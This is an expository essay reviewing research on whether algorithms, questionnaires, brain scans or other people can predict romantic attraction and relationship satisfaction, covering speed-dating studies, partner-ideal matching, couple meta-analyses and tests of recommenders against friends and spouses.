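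Weak rules are harder to exclude. The 181 measures for each man and 181 for each woman make 32,761 pairings of his trait with hers. If 300 of those pairings each explained 0.1% of the differences in compatibility, together they could explain 30%. But a researcher testing all the pairings, with a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, would need roughly 32,000 dates to have a good chance of detecting a particular one of the 300. Joel and colleagues raise this possibility and compare it with genetics, where researchers need many thousands of participants to find small effects. Their simulated daters don't rule it out, because a method that finds a few noticeable combinations can still miss hundreds of faint ones.

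This objection gives companies the most hope, because a large dating service could collect data on 32,000 dates and a university laboratory is unlikely to. But the service would have to record how much people liked each other after meeting, not just whom they swiped on.

Some evidence comes from larger samples of established couples. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 studies that had followed couples over time. People's own traits alone predicted about 19% of the differences in how satisfied they were, and their views of the relationship predicted about 45%. Combining the traits with the views predicted only about 1 percentage point more than the views alone, even though the researchers had both partners' answers. If some kinds of people were happy only with certain other kinds, the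 traits should have added more. But these people had already chosen each other, so the data did not include pairs who would have disliked each other on sight.

The students may also have been too alike. They attended one university and their average age was under 20. If half the men and half the women at a party were 20, the rest were 40, and they all rated dates of their own age 7 and the others 3, everyone would give and receive an average of 5. The actor and partner effects would all be zero, but the relationship effects would be 2 or −2, and people's ages would predict them perfectly.

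Joel and colleagues accept that a more varied group might match by age, religion or social background. A dating service with varied members could therefore truthfully claim to predict some compatibility. But its customers can already filter by age and religion, and people pay for a personality questionnaire hoping it adds something beyond that. The students were not especially alike in personality. Their answers covered a range of at least five points on 88% of the measures that used a seven-point scale.

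Another objection is that the researchers used only what people said about themselves. They chose established measures, which other researchers had cited 96,236 times in total by March 2017. But students may not know how they come across, and a questionnaire doesn't record their voice or how they listen. If compatibility depends on these things, better data might make it possible to predict it before two people meet.

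Finally, four minutes is short. A student's special liking for someone after that time may be a passing mood, in which case it would be neither predictable nor important. Or traits may start to matter only later, when people know each other well enough to notice them. Researchers have since tested both possibilities.

### Weeks and months later

In *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (2022), Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues followed speed daters after the event to see whether first impressions lasted. Two of their three studies used the same Northwestern events as Joel and colleagues, plus one for men who date men. The third used three-minute dates at a 2015 anime convention in Toronto. In all, 559 people went on more than 6,600 dates. When two people said yes to each other, the researchers surveyed them for one to four months about whether they had been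 in touch and what they felt.

The researchers split each person's first impression into actor, partner and relationship effects and used each to predict what happened next. The table shows odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no connection, and a ratio of 1.43 means that a one-unit rise in the effect multiplies the odds by 1.43, which would turn a 50% chance into a 59% chance.

| What happened after the event | Partner effect | Relationship effect | Actor effect |
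|---|---|---|---|
| Made the first contact | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| Met up or kept in touch | 1.15 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Still had romantic interest | 2.45 | 1.75 | 1.13 |

People contacted both matches whom everyone had liked (general appeal) and matches whom they in particular had liked (compatibility). General appeal better predicted whom they wanted, but compatibility better predicted whether two people met or kept talking. This might be because popular people have too many matches to keep up with. Meeting or continuing to talk was also more likely if the other person had especially liked them in return (odds ratio 1.47).

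Averaged over all the outcomes, the correlation was 0.22 for partner effects and 0.15 for relationship effects. With a correlation of 0.15, you would pick the better of two options 55 times in 100, so a four-minute impression is a weak guide to the following weeks. It is still evidence that early compatibility is more than a mood, because the relationship effects that the questionnaires failed to predict at Northwestern were related to what happened later. Baxter and colleagues didn't measure how impressions changed afterwards, but they cite research suggesting that relationship effects grow and partner effects shrink as people get to know each other. That would make compatibility more important later but no easier to predict.

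The other possibility, that traits need time to show, is harder to test because researchers usually stop following people who never become a couple. For *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2022) recruited 208 single first-year students and asked each, every three weeks from October to April, to name the two people they were most interested in. Once a student had named someone, the student kept answering questions about that person until the study ended, even if nothing had happened between them. This produced 7,179 reports on 1,065 potential partners, of whom 11% became someone the student dated.

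The researchers preregistered their analysis, meaning they published the plan before carrying it out, which prevents the kind of freedom that Gottman's critics complained about. One set of predictors contained 159 measures of the student, such as personality and sex drive. The other contained 30 judgements of the particular partner, such as how attractive or exciting the partner seemed and how much the two had confided in each other.

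The student's own traits explained about 11% of the differences in interest when the student first named someone, and the judgements of the partner explained about 36%. The important question is whether adding the traits to the judgements improves the prediction. If anxious students are especially drawn to dependable partners, for example, knowing how anxious a student is should improve a prediction based on how dependable the partner seems. Adding all 159 measures to the judgements explained about 3 more percentage points on average, a gain that was not distinguishable from chance in any of the 16 statistical tests. Students were also no more interested in partners who fitted the ideals they had stated beforehand.

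The 3 points may be too high. In most of the analyses, the researchers chose which measures to keep using the same students on whom they then tested the predictions, so the answers they were trying to predict could have influenced the choice. Reviewers asked for a stricter version, in which the researchers chose the measures on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In that version, the student's traits alone never explained more than 3.1%, and they often predicted worse than guessing the average.

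The predictions did not improve over time either. No model explained as much as 10% of the differences in students' last reports on a partner, or more than 2.4% of the change in interest over the months. Interest usually fell by nearly one point on a seven-point scale within three weeks of a student first naming someone.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about compatibility. The potential partners never filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers could test whether a student's traits interacted with the student's view of the partner, but not with the partner's own traits. Students also named only people they already liked, so the data would miss a strong form of incompatibility, in which a certain kind of student never likes a certain kind of person.

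So the study makes it less likely that traits simply need a few months to matter, but it doesn't replace the experiment that Joel and colleagues asked for in 2017. Researchers would have to question people before they meet anyone, follow them through several relationships, and separate the three effects throughout. Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

### Brain scans, brain signals and behaviour

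Some researchers have measured people's brains instead of relying on their descriptions of themselves. Kajimura, Ito and Izuma (2021), in *Brain Knows Who Is on the Same Wavelength*, presented their work as an answer to the failure of the questionnaires. They scanned the brains of 42 volunteers in Japan for ten minutes while each stared at a cross. Several days later, the volunteers went on three-minute dates with one another, and each picked at least half of their dates as people they would like to talk to again.

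The researchers calculated how closely activity in every pair of 116 brain regions rose and fell together in each scan, which gave 6,670 numbers per person. For each couple, they took the difference between the man's numbers and the woman's. They report that a machine learning model used these differences to predict which pairs were compatible, and that it relied on both similarities and dissimilarities.

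The scans came before the dates, so answers could not have leaked through the timing. But the definition of compatibility does not fully separate it from popularity. Everyone had to choose at least half of their dates, which limits differences in how often people choose others (actor effects) but not in how often they are chosen (partner effects), so two popular people would often count as compatible. Suppose one man's scan is unlike anyone else's and few women choose him. All of his pairs show a large difference between the scans, and most end in rejection. A model trained on most of his pairs can then classify the others correctly, having learned only that he is unpopular.

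Testing the model on people it had never seen would remove this possibility. Kajimura and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to check their method on another dataset. If they split the dates by pairs here too, the same man could appear in both the training and the test data. With only 42 people, each person's popularity could affect the result a great deal. A similar design with new people, scored on relationship effects, would be worth doing, and success would seriously challenge the earthquake view.

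In the most careful recent study of this kind, *Neural similarity predicts whether strangers become friends* (2025), Shen, Hyon and colleagues scanned the brains of 41 students, most of them within a few days of their arrival on a graduate course, while they watched film clips. Eight months later the researchers asked the whole class of nearly 300 who was friends with whom. Of the 820 possible pairs among the 41 students, 93 had become friends, 544 had a friend in common, and 183 were further apart in the friendship network.

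The study's title suggests a result more useful for matchmaking than the one it found. Before they met, friends had not been more similar than all the other pairs combined, or than pairs with a friend in common. They had been more similar only than the 183 most distant pairs, in one area at the front of the brain, and similarities in background seemed to account for this. More interestingly, pairs who grew closer between the second and the eighth month had been more similar as strangers, in 42 parts of the brain, than pairs who drifted apart, and background did not explain most of that difference. But they did not differ from all the other pairs combined. An algorithm that recommends friends has to distinguish them from everyone else, including the many pairs between the extremes.

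*Predicting conversational satisfaction of face-to-face conversation through interpersonal similarity* applies the same idea to strangers' first conversations, using scans of the resting brain. Other researchers record the brain later, when the person is already reacting to someone. In an early speed-dating study, Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues found that the strength of brain signals that combine judgments of a prospective partner's appeal predicted who would match, according to Science News' *Your brain on speed dating*. For *Interpersonal neural synchronization could predict the outcome of mate choice*, researchers recorded both people's brains during the date, which is too late to help a matchmaker choose the pair.

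Zazon and Nissim (2025), in *Can your brain signals reveal your romantic emotions?*, came closest to a product that an app might use. Their 61 participants used a simulated dating app while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity. Each participant looked at 200 photos and said whether they found the person attractive. The researchers then gave them made-up feedback about whether some of the people they liked had liked their picture back. Hedrih (2025), in *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI*, reports that the best models were 71.3% accurate for attraction and 81.3% for rejection.

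The models used signals recorded while the participant looked at a photo, so they did not predict anything about a meeting. The participant gave the same information a moment later by answering the question. The 81.3% figure concerns reactions to feedback the app had just shown.

Hedrih adds that the models were more accurate for picky participants, perhaps because they have stronger brain responses. The base rate could produce the same pattern, because always guessing "no" is right more often for someone who likes few of the photos. Unless Zazon and Nissim corrected for this, the models would be more accurate for picky people even with a useless signal.

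The result also mixes personal taste with general appeal, since some photos presumably attracted almost everyone. Participants attracted to women all saw the same 200 women, so the researchers have a grid like Ruth's with about 30 raters. Subtracting each photo's average appeal would show whether the signals contain any information about individual taste.

Behaviour during a conversation may be better evidence of compatibility. Eastwick and colleagues noted in 2022 that no machine learning study had tested whether people's traits affect how they respond to a partner's behaviour, such as whether agreeable people like partners who give compliments. None of the brain studies used voice recordings made before the participants met, although Known already interviews its users by voice.

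In *Social and nonsocial synchrony are interrelated and romantically attractive*, Cohen, Abargil and colleagues (2024) studied synchrony, the tendency of two people's physiological signals to rise and fall together. In an online experiment, 144 participants rated an actor and an actress, and the amount of synchrony between the two affected how attractive they seemed. In a speed-dating experiment with 48 people, some participants synchronised well with whomever they met and also did better on a task that involved no partner. Their dates rated them as more attractive. This is a partner effect, so measuring it would help a matchmaker predict who will be popular, but not which pairs will be compatible.

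## Better than self-report: what people's own answers predict

Nearly every test of preference prediction uses people's own answers, which can serve three purposes. They are the algorithm's input when a dating site asks Ruth about her personality. They are what the algorithm is compared against when the site claims to know better than she does which men she will like. Often they are also the outcome, because the obvious way to find out how Ruth's date went is to ask her. Even the researchers who measured brain activity or synchrony had to ask people whom they liked.

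When the same person supplies the input and the outcome, the two can agree for reasons unrelated to predicting preferences. Ruth might fill in both on a cheerful afternoon and mark everything a point higher than she would have the next day. Her mood would then make a model that predicts one answer from the other look more accurate. Answering habits have the same effect and last longer. If some people in a sample use the top of every scale and others stay in the middle, any two of their answers will be correlated across the sample.

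If two answers correlate $a$ and $b$ with a shared influence, such as the person's mood, and have nothing else in common, they correlate $a \times b$ with each other. Two answers that each correlate 0.7 with mood would therefore correlate 0.49 with each other, and one would seem to explain 24% of the variance in the other.

### One feeling behind many answers

Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, looked for a shared influence on people's answers to the questionnaires that psychologists give to couples. They asked 2,000 Americans in relationships how far they agreed with each of 206 statements, nearly all from published scales of relationship satisfaction and related qualities. The statements covered 27 topics that researchers treat as distinct, including trust, communication and commitment. Kim and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method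 of searching for a few hidden quantities that would explain why some answers go together.

A single general factor, which they call Q and interpret as the person's overall feeling about the relationship, accounted for 73% of the variance that the statements had in common. In a second study, with 1,439 people and 408 statements on 34 topics, it accounted for 82%.

For example, in the first study, agreement with "My partner understands me" correlated 0.89 with Q, and agreement with a statement about being very happy in the relationship correlated 0.88. By the rule above, Q alone makes the two statements correlate 0.78. A researcher who used feeling understood to predict happiness would explain about 61% of the variance. Nearly all of that correlation could come from people expressing one feeling twice, but the researcher might conclude that feeling understood makes relationships happy.

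This is usually called sentiment override. Someone who can't remember how often their partner hugged them last week reasons that they are happy, so it must have been often. A more innocent explanation is that good relationships are good in most respects, since a partner who listens may well be kind and faithful too. One person's answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But Q is more than a habit of giving high marks, because it correlated only 0.34 with how highly people rated themselves on unrelated things such as athletic ability and general knowledge.

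Answers about specific events depended less on Q than judgements did. For example, a statement that the partner pushes, slaps or hits during arguments correlated only 0.15 with Q. So a few questions about what happened may give an algorithm more information than another twenty about how things feel.

### Do people like what they say they want?

Dating sites usually ask customers to describe the partner they want. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of such stated ideals so far, surveying 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages. Participants rated how desirable 35 attributes would be in an ideal partner, from 1 to 11, and how well the same attributes described their current partner or, if they were single, the person they would most like to be with. The researchers measured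 the outcome with six more statements about that person, such as whether they were the first one the participant would turn to with a problem. A journal reviewed the design and analysis before data collection began.

They used four measures of a match because earlier researchers had favoured different ones and reached opposite conclusions. The crudest takes one attribute at a time. People who valued an attribute more tended to report more of it in their partner, with an average correlation of 0.33. But this correlation doesn't take into account how much they liked the partner. A happy woman may credit her partner with the qualities she values, or come to value the ones he has.

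The pattern metric compares a person's whole list of ideals with their whole description of the partner. The table shows how it works for four of the 35 attributes. The average ideals are rounded from the study, and the other numbers are made up.

| | Loyal | Ambitious | Religious | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ideal partner | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Average ideal partner | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
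| Ben, as Ruth sees him | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Average real partner | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The first step is to correlate Ruth's ideals with her description of Ben, which gives 0.81. The researchers calculated this correlation for every participant, then tested how well it predicted how much each one liked the partner. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations, which is the same as a correlation when there is only one predictor.

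Ben's 0.81 is misleading, though. He is loyal and fairly organised, which almost everybody wants, so he would fit nearly any list. The corrected pattern metric deals with this by subtracting the average for each trait. Ruth's ideals become 0, 1, −1 and 0, so she wants slightly more ambition and slightly less religion than most people do. Ben's scores become 0, −1, 1 and 0, which is the reverse, and the correlation drops to −1. With this correction, the effect in the whole sample was 0.19.

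Subtracting the averages does not remove everything that people's answers have in common. Suppose Olga rates her preference for loyalty 11 and for disorganisation 1, and gives the average rating for the other two traits. She describes Carl as 11 for loyalty, 1 for disorganisation and average for the rest. Her corrected match with him is 0.97, even though she differs from other people only in holding the common preferences more strongly, and nearly anyone would like Carl as she describes him.

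To separate her taste from everyone's, the researchers calculated a normative match, the correlation between the *average* ideals and the participant's description of the partner. It is 0.98 for Carl and 0.92 for Ben. When they put the normative and corrected matches into one equation, the normative match had an effect of 0.34 and the corrected match only 0.11, which is what a person's own stated taste adds to the preferences that most people share.

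An algorithm could therefore do better than a literal reading of Ruth's form by ignoring the form and ranking men by what people want in general. But the 0.34 is not a forecast either, because the participants described their own partners, and someone in love is likely to describe a partner as loyal, supportive and attractive. Q therefore probably accounts for some of the normative effect too.

The level metric shows how little a single attribute contributes. Let $T$ be how much of an attribute a person sees in the partner, $I$ how much of it they want in an ideal one, and $E$ how much they like the partner, all in standard deviations from the average. Then, leaving out random error,

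$$E = b_1 I + b_2 T + b_3\, I\,T.$$

The last term tests the ideals, because $b_3$ measures how much more an attribute increases liking when a person's ideal for it is one standard deviation higher. Averaged over the 35 attributes, $b_2$ was 0.27 and $b_3$ was 0.04, so people's ideals made little difference. When a partner had one standard deviation more of an attribute, people with an average ideal liked them 0.27 standard deviations more, compared with 0.31 for people whose ideal was one standard deviation higher and 0.23 for people whose ideal was one standard deviation lower.

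The numbers are small partly because everybody wants most of the attributes on the list. Almost everyone wants honesty, for example, so people's ideals differ too little to explain why their reactions differ. For attributes related to warmth and trustworthiness, $b_3$ was 0.00. The main exception was religion, at 0.13. A partner's religiousness had almost no effect on liking overall (0.04), so the effect was roughly 0.17 for people who wanted more religion than average and −0.09 for people who wanted less. Because people differ in this way, a dating site can use their answers about religion to match them.

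The other reason is that each of the 35 attributes has only a small effect, and these effects become visible only when the pattern metric pools them. A researcher would need 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, and no earlier study had come close to that.

### What has changed since 2014

Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues (2014) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences*. People's feelings about a partner correlated about 0.40 with the partner's looks and about 0.10 with the partner's earning prospects. Both correlations were much the same for men and women, although men say they care more about looks and women about money.

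The newer data also show similar effects for men and women. Looks had an effect of 0.46 for heterosexual men and 0.45 for heterosexual women, and earning potential had effects of 0.27 and 0.28. "Sexy" ranked 23rd out of 35 in women's stated ideals, but fifth by its effect on how much they liked someone.

Several of the same researchers used to think that stated ideals predict how people feel about an established partner but not about someone they are only attracted to. In the 2024 study, the corrected match mattered about as much for single people (0.19) as for people in relationships (0.17). The old contrast may have come from the measures. Researchers who studied couples tended to use the uncorrected pattern metric, which gives large effects, while those who studied first attraction tended to look at single attributes, which give tiny ones. So stated ideals have a small predictive effect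 at both stages, which is more than the earlier studies of attraction had suggested.

A matchmaker has to use the ideals people state before they meet a partner, so Eastwick and colleagues also questioned 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. For the 189 who were single the first time and had a partner the second, earlier ideals predicted how they felt about the new partner. The corrected match was 0.24, the same as for people who had been with one partner throughout. Another 687 were still single and answered about the person they most wanted. Their earlier ideals did not predict how they felt about that person (0.01).

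The result for the new couples is encouraging, but they described their partners after getting together, and a matchmaker would need the descriptions beforehand. The researchers expect a smaller effect if partners describe themselves, as they do on a dating site, and use 0.10 as a conservative figure. At 0.10, Ruth's form would pick the better of two men 53 times in 100.

The results for single people are harder to explain. Perhaps rejections in the meantime had changed what they wanted. Or perhaps people see their ideals in someone they fancy only when a survey has just reminded them of those ideals. That would be a problem for any study that collects ideals and descriptions of the person on the same day, as the main survey did. Wishful description can't fully explain the main survey's result, though, because education, which participants reported as a fact about the partner, also showed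 a small matching effect (0.06).

### Satisfaction in couples

Couples can answer questions about their relationship that no dating site could have asked before they met. In 2020, Joel and colleagues combined 43 studies from 29 laboratories, which followed 11,196 couples for 14 months on average. Both partners answered questions, so the researchers could compare how well a person's own answers and their partner's answers explained that person's satisfaction.

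| Answers used to predict a person's satisfaction | Explained at the start of the study | Could exist before the couple met? |
|---|---|---|
| Their own judgements of the relationship | 45% | No |
| Their own traits | 19% | Mostly |
| Their partner's judgements of the relationship | 15% | No |
| Their partner's traits | 5% | Mostly |
| All of these together | 44% | No |

The highest figure, 45%, comes from the input that most resembles the outcome. The best predictors among the judgements were how committed the partner seemed, how much the person appreciated the partner and how satisfied they were with their sex life. Given Kim's study, which Joel and Eastwick also worked on, a good part of the 45% seems likely to come from using satisfaction to predict itself.

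The partner's judgements explained 15%. They give a cleaner measure because a different person filled in the form, with a different mood and different habits of answering. The gap between 45% and 15% is only a rough guide to how much depends on the same person answering twice, because two partners can also experience the same relationship differently.

Joel and colleagues worried about this overlap in 2020, so they left trust, intimacy, love and passion out of the inputs. In a stricter version they dropped eight more, including appreciation and conflict. The judgements explained less each time inputs were removed, but partners' answers and people's own traits still added little, at most 1.9 percentage points at the start of the studies and 3.5 at the end.

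Predictions of later satisfaction were weaker. Judgements made at the start of each study explained up to 18% of the variance in satisfaction at the end, and traits explained up to 12%. Neither set of inputs included satisfaction at the start, which is an obvious alternative predictor because someone who is content today will probably be content next year. Predicting the *change* in satisfaction is a fairer test of foresight, and no combination of answers explained more than 5% of the variance in that change. The questionnaires could identify happy couples, but they were almost no help in predicting which of them would become less happy.

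That leaves the traits, which a dating site could collect in advance. The most reliable predictors were life satisfaction, negative emotions, depression and two forms of insecure attachment. The participants were already in relationships when they answered, and a bad relationship can make someone depressed, so the same questions might predict less if people answered them while single.

Even the full 19% would be of little use for choosing a partner, because Ruth's traits are the same whomever she dates. The partner's traits, which explained 5%, do help her choose, but only as popularity does, by showing who tends to make a good partner for anyone. An algorithm that pairs particular people needs combinations of both partners' traits, and a model that included both sets explained 21%, less than the sum of the separate figures. Partner ideals, which dating sites ask about in detail, ranked last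 among the 34 kinds of trait that the studies measured most often.

Some researchers look in couples' behavior for what self-reports miss. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, studied the emotions of 101 couples during one positive and one negative interaction. Two years later, 17 couples had separated. Two measures from the positive interaction predicted which couples separated, namely how much each partner's emotions varied and how closely the two partners' emotions were linked, while emotions in the negative interaction did not. This is surprising because John Gottman's work concentrated on couples discussing their problems. But the analysis was exploratory and included only 17 break-ups, so the finding needs repeating on new couples before anyone relies on it.

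### Similar partners

The simplest rule for combining two people's questionnaires is to pair those who gave similar answers. Actual similarity is measured by comparing two people's answers, while perceived similarity is one person's belief about how alike they are. Matthew Montoya, Robert Horton and Jeffrey Kirchner combined the results of 313 studies in *Is Actual Similarity Necessary for Attraction?* (2008). Actual similarity was strongly associated with attraction when people read about a stranger they never met. The association was weaker once people had talked, and it was no longer significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity was associated with attraction at every stage.

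This looks like sentiment override again, because people who are fond of someone may come to feel they have a lot in common. It also explains why a similarity-based rule can seem right to customers reading profiles but fail when they meet.

Among married couples, similarity in personality has little to do with relationship satisfaction. Portia Dyrenforth, Deborah Kashy and colleagues (2010) analysed large national samples from Australia, Britain and Germany. A person's own personality explained about 6% of the differences in relationship satisfaction, and their partner's explained between 1% and 3%. Similarity between the two explained less than an additional 0.5%. Like the couples in the 43 studies, though, these people had already chosen each other.

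### Forecasts of one's own future

The comparisons so far have set algorithms against people's descriptions of themselves or of an ideal partner, but people can also make the forecast directly. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross (1999) asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' relationships would last. The students were more optimistic and more confident than the others, and their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

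A forecast can be wrong about how long relationships will last or about which will last longer, and people who make the first mistake may still understand their own relationships. Suppose four students' relationships will last 15, 12, 9 and 6 months, and the students predict 30, 24, 18 and 12. They are wrong by 10.5 months on average, while a parent who predicts 10 months for all four is wrong by only 3. But the students' forecasts put the relationships in the right order, and halving them would give all four correct durations, whereas the parent's forecasts give no indication of which relationship will last longest.

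MacDonald and Ross found evidence that the students' forecasts went wrong mainly because the students didn't use relevant information they already had. When everyone rated the quality of the relationship instead of forecasting its length, the students' ratings tended to predict which relationships would survive better than the roommates' and parents' ratings did. Someone in love can notice that the couple quarrels every weekend, rate the relationship lower because of it, and still expect it to last.

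People have no relationship to draw on when they predict how a first date will go. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked 25 women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some predicted from the man's profile and photograph. Others were told only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's predictions were off by about half as much, although most of the women believed the profile would be the better guide.

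Self-prediction did much worse here, but that doesn't show that strangers know a woman's taste. The other woman's report reflects how enjoyable these five-minute dates usually are, which would correct a forecast that was too high or too low for everyone. It also reflects the man's partner effect, because a man who was good company on one date was probably good company on a later one. It can't reflect the relationship effect, which is specific to each pair. And because each woman forecast her enjoyment of only one date, the experiment couldn't test whether a profile or a stranger's report would help her more in choosing between two men.

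### Forecasting as a research programme

Gordon, Thorson and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that relationship researchers should learn from weather forecasting. Since 1938, when a hurricane struck New England with almost no warning, meteorologists have collected vast numbers of observations, issued forecasts and used the errors to improve their models. Relationship research has mostly tried to explain what happens on average. Gordon and colleagues say it cannot yet predict whether two particular people will be attracted to each other or form a relationship, or when that relationship will end.

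They propose to follow both partners over periods from moments to whole lives, use smartphones and AI to help collect and analyze the data, and record the circumstances a couple lives in. This would be a large change, because a review that Kim and colleagues cite found that 96% of 771 studies published in prominent journals between 2014 and 2018 used self-report, while observation and reports from other people were rare.

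Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with weather has limits. The atmosphere obeys physical laws that are easier to model than a romance, and a storm doesn't change course because someone has forecast it. The researchers are not certain that useful forecasts of relationships are possible. But they point out that if rich data on both people still revealed no combination of traits that predicts attraction, the earthquake view would be much stronger, and researchers could stop looking for a matching formula.

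### What an algorithm would have to add

If an algorithm's only information about Ruth is her own answers, it can outperform her only by making better use of them. The studies suggest several ways to do this. It can learn from other people's records that people in love tend to overestimate how long their relationships will last, and shorten her forecast. It can ignore her forecast and use her description of the relationship, which seems to be the better guide. Or it can rank men by what most people like. All of these could improve her decisions without any insight into her particular taste.

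The difficulty of the test should depend on what the company claims. If it says only that customers do better with the algorithm than with their first guess, Ruth's unaided forecast is a fair comparison. If it claims to know her better than she knows herself, her forecast should also draw on the past cases that the company used to train its model. In the example of the four students, a neural network that had learned to halve every forecast would do much better than the students' own forecasts, but no better than those forecasts divided by two.

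The inputs also have to date from before the meeting, to rule out leakage. The outcome should come later and, where possible, from something other than Ruth's ratings, such as whether she and Ben met again. Satisfaction has no such outside measure, so a researcher can measure it several months after the inputs, include Ruth's earlier satisfaction among the rival predictors, and allow for the fact that she wouldn't give exactly the same answer twice.

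If the algorithm still adds something after all this, it must be using information from outside Ruth's own answers or a connection between them that she missed. The company could find out which by removing the other person's answers and running the test again. If the accuracy stayed the same, the algorithm would have predicted only her actor effect.

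## Better than other people: strangers, friends, partners and surrogates

Instead of predicting for herself which of two men she would enjoy meeting, Ruth could ask her sister, a colleague or a paid matchmaker. Some of them might do better than she would, just as roommates and parents predicted better than students how long the students' relationships would last. A company that claims to beat "people" at predicting her preferences could mean any of these people, and some are much harder to beat than others.

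*Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) lists some earlier results on how well people predict each other's preferences. In one study, people's predictions correlated 0.08 with the truth for the average American consumer and 0.51 for their own spouse. In another, couples predicting each other's liking for activities such as cleaning a room or playing board games reached a correlation of 0.57, and college roommates reached 0.44. But spouses predicting each other's reactions to new product ideas reached only 0.27. An algorithm with a correlation of 0.4 would therefore beat a spouse on new products and lose to a roommate on such activities.

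### A fair contest

Suppose a dating company wants to compare its algorithm with Ruth's sister, using twenty men whom Ruth is about to meet.

The company has to decide what information the algorithm and the sister each get. The algorithm might have the men's questionnaires and the ratings of 10,000 other women, while the sister has known Ruth for thirty years. If both use whatever they would have in real life, Ruth learns which one to consult. If both get only the questionnaires, the test shows which one draws better conclusions from them. If the algorithm wins the first kind of test, the company can't claim that it understands Ruth better than her sister does, because the algorithm may have had more information.

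The person and the model should answer the same question on the same scale. If Ruth gives low marks, her sister could rank the men correctly and still predict too high a rating for each, like the four students in the earlier example, who predicted twice the true length of every relationship. A model that had Ruth's earlier ratings would have adjusted for her low marks, so comparing average errors would favour the model, while comparing rankings would not.

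A model also has the advantage of training on thousands of cases with the answers, whereas the sister makes twenty predictions and usually doesn't learn whether any were right. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite evidence that even a little feedback improves people's predictions about others.

The company should score the algorithm and the sister on the same men, because the sister's accuracy will rise if she can skip the ones she is unsure about. It should also report how many judges it used. Averaging twelve people's guesses usually gives a better forecast than one person's, since their errors partly cancel, so a panel of twelve is harder to beat than one sister.

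Finally, the comparison needs a baseline, such as a list of the men in order of popularity. If the sister and the algorithm both do worse than that list, it hardly matters which of them did better.

### Jokes

In *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found that a recommender system predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. People ought to do well at this task, since friends make each other laugh and a computer has no sense of humour.

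Cass Sunstein described one of their studies in the Valley News. Pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, sat at separate computers and rated the same 12 jokes. Each then saw the partner's ratings of four jokes, picked at random, and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. The algorithm did the same task, using the ratings of 454 people from this study and earlier ones to work out how people's reactions to any four of the jokes relate to their reactions to the rest.

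In its simplest form, a model like this predicts Ruth's rating of joke 9 as

$$\text{average rating of joke 9} + \sum_{k} w_k \,(\text{Ruth's rating of joke } k - \text{average rating of joke } k),$$

where the sum runs over the four jokes whose ratings it has, and each weight $w_k$ reflects how closely people's reactions to joke $k$ and joke 9 go together. Say joke 9 averages 5.5. Ruth rated one joke 2 points above its average, with a weight of 0.3, and another 1 point below, with a weight of 0.1, and she gave the other two their average ratings. The prediction is 5.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 6.

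The first term is the joke's popularity, and the rest adjusts for Ruth's taste. If all the weights were zero, the model would make the same prediction for everybody.

The comparison was fair in that the human and the algorithm saw the same four ratings and predicted the same eight. The human also knew the partner personally and had read the jokes, while the algorithm made its predictions without reading them. But the algorithm had hundreds of other people's reactions to the jokes, and the human had only their own.

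The algorithm was slightly better than people at predicting which jokes others found funniest. It was right 61% of the time and the humans 57%, according to *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes an article in Forbes. Forbes counted 75 pairs of participants and Sunstein 61. In the Forbes account, 71% of participants had known each other for more than five years. If the percentages refer to picking the funnier of two jokes, guessing would score 50%, and the two results correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.22. In 25 such choices, the algorithm would on average get one more right than a friend.

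We also need to know how much of the 61% could have been achieved by a popularity list, which ranks the jokes by average rating. Such a list would identify the funnier of two jokes 61% of the time if about 11% of the variation in one person's ratings came from some jokes being funnier to everyone. That is a small share compared with the Northwestern speed daters, among whom differences in general appeal accounted for about a quarter of the variation in desire. So the algorithm could have beaten people's friends without taking anyone's individual sense of humour into account. Whether it did depends on how much the four ratings improved on the popularity list.

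Sunstein concluded that consulting an algorithm is probably the best way to find out what a spouse will find funny. This is reasonable advice if a few hundred people have already rated the jokes. It doesn't follow that the algorithm has more information about the spouse than their partner does. The experiment didn't show partners the 454 people's average ratings, and a wife who had seen them might have predicted as accurately as the algorithm.

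Yeomans and colleagues also found that people disliked relying on the recommender, partly because they thought the way a person makes recommendations was easier to understand.

### Couples and each other's tastes

Scheibehenne and colleagues reported a popularity baseline. They asked 58 couples to rate 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a scale from 1 to 4. Each person then predicted their partner's ratings. Six to eight weeks later, 100 of the participants rated everything again, and nearly all of them had partners who did too.

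| Way of predicting a person's rating | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Assuming they agree with their partner | 34.5% |
| Giving the most common answer for each item | 39.9% |
| Asking their partner to predict | 40.2% |
| Using the person's own answer from weeks earlier | 53.1% |

The partners, some of whom had been together for forty years, did about as well as a stranger who knew what most participants had said. The partners expected to be right about 61.7% of the time.

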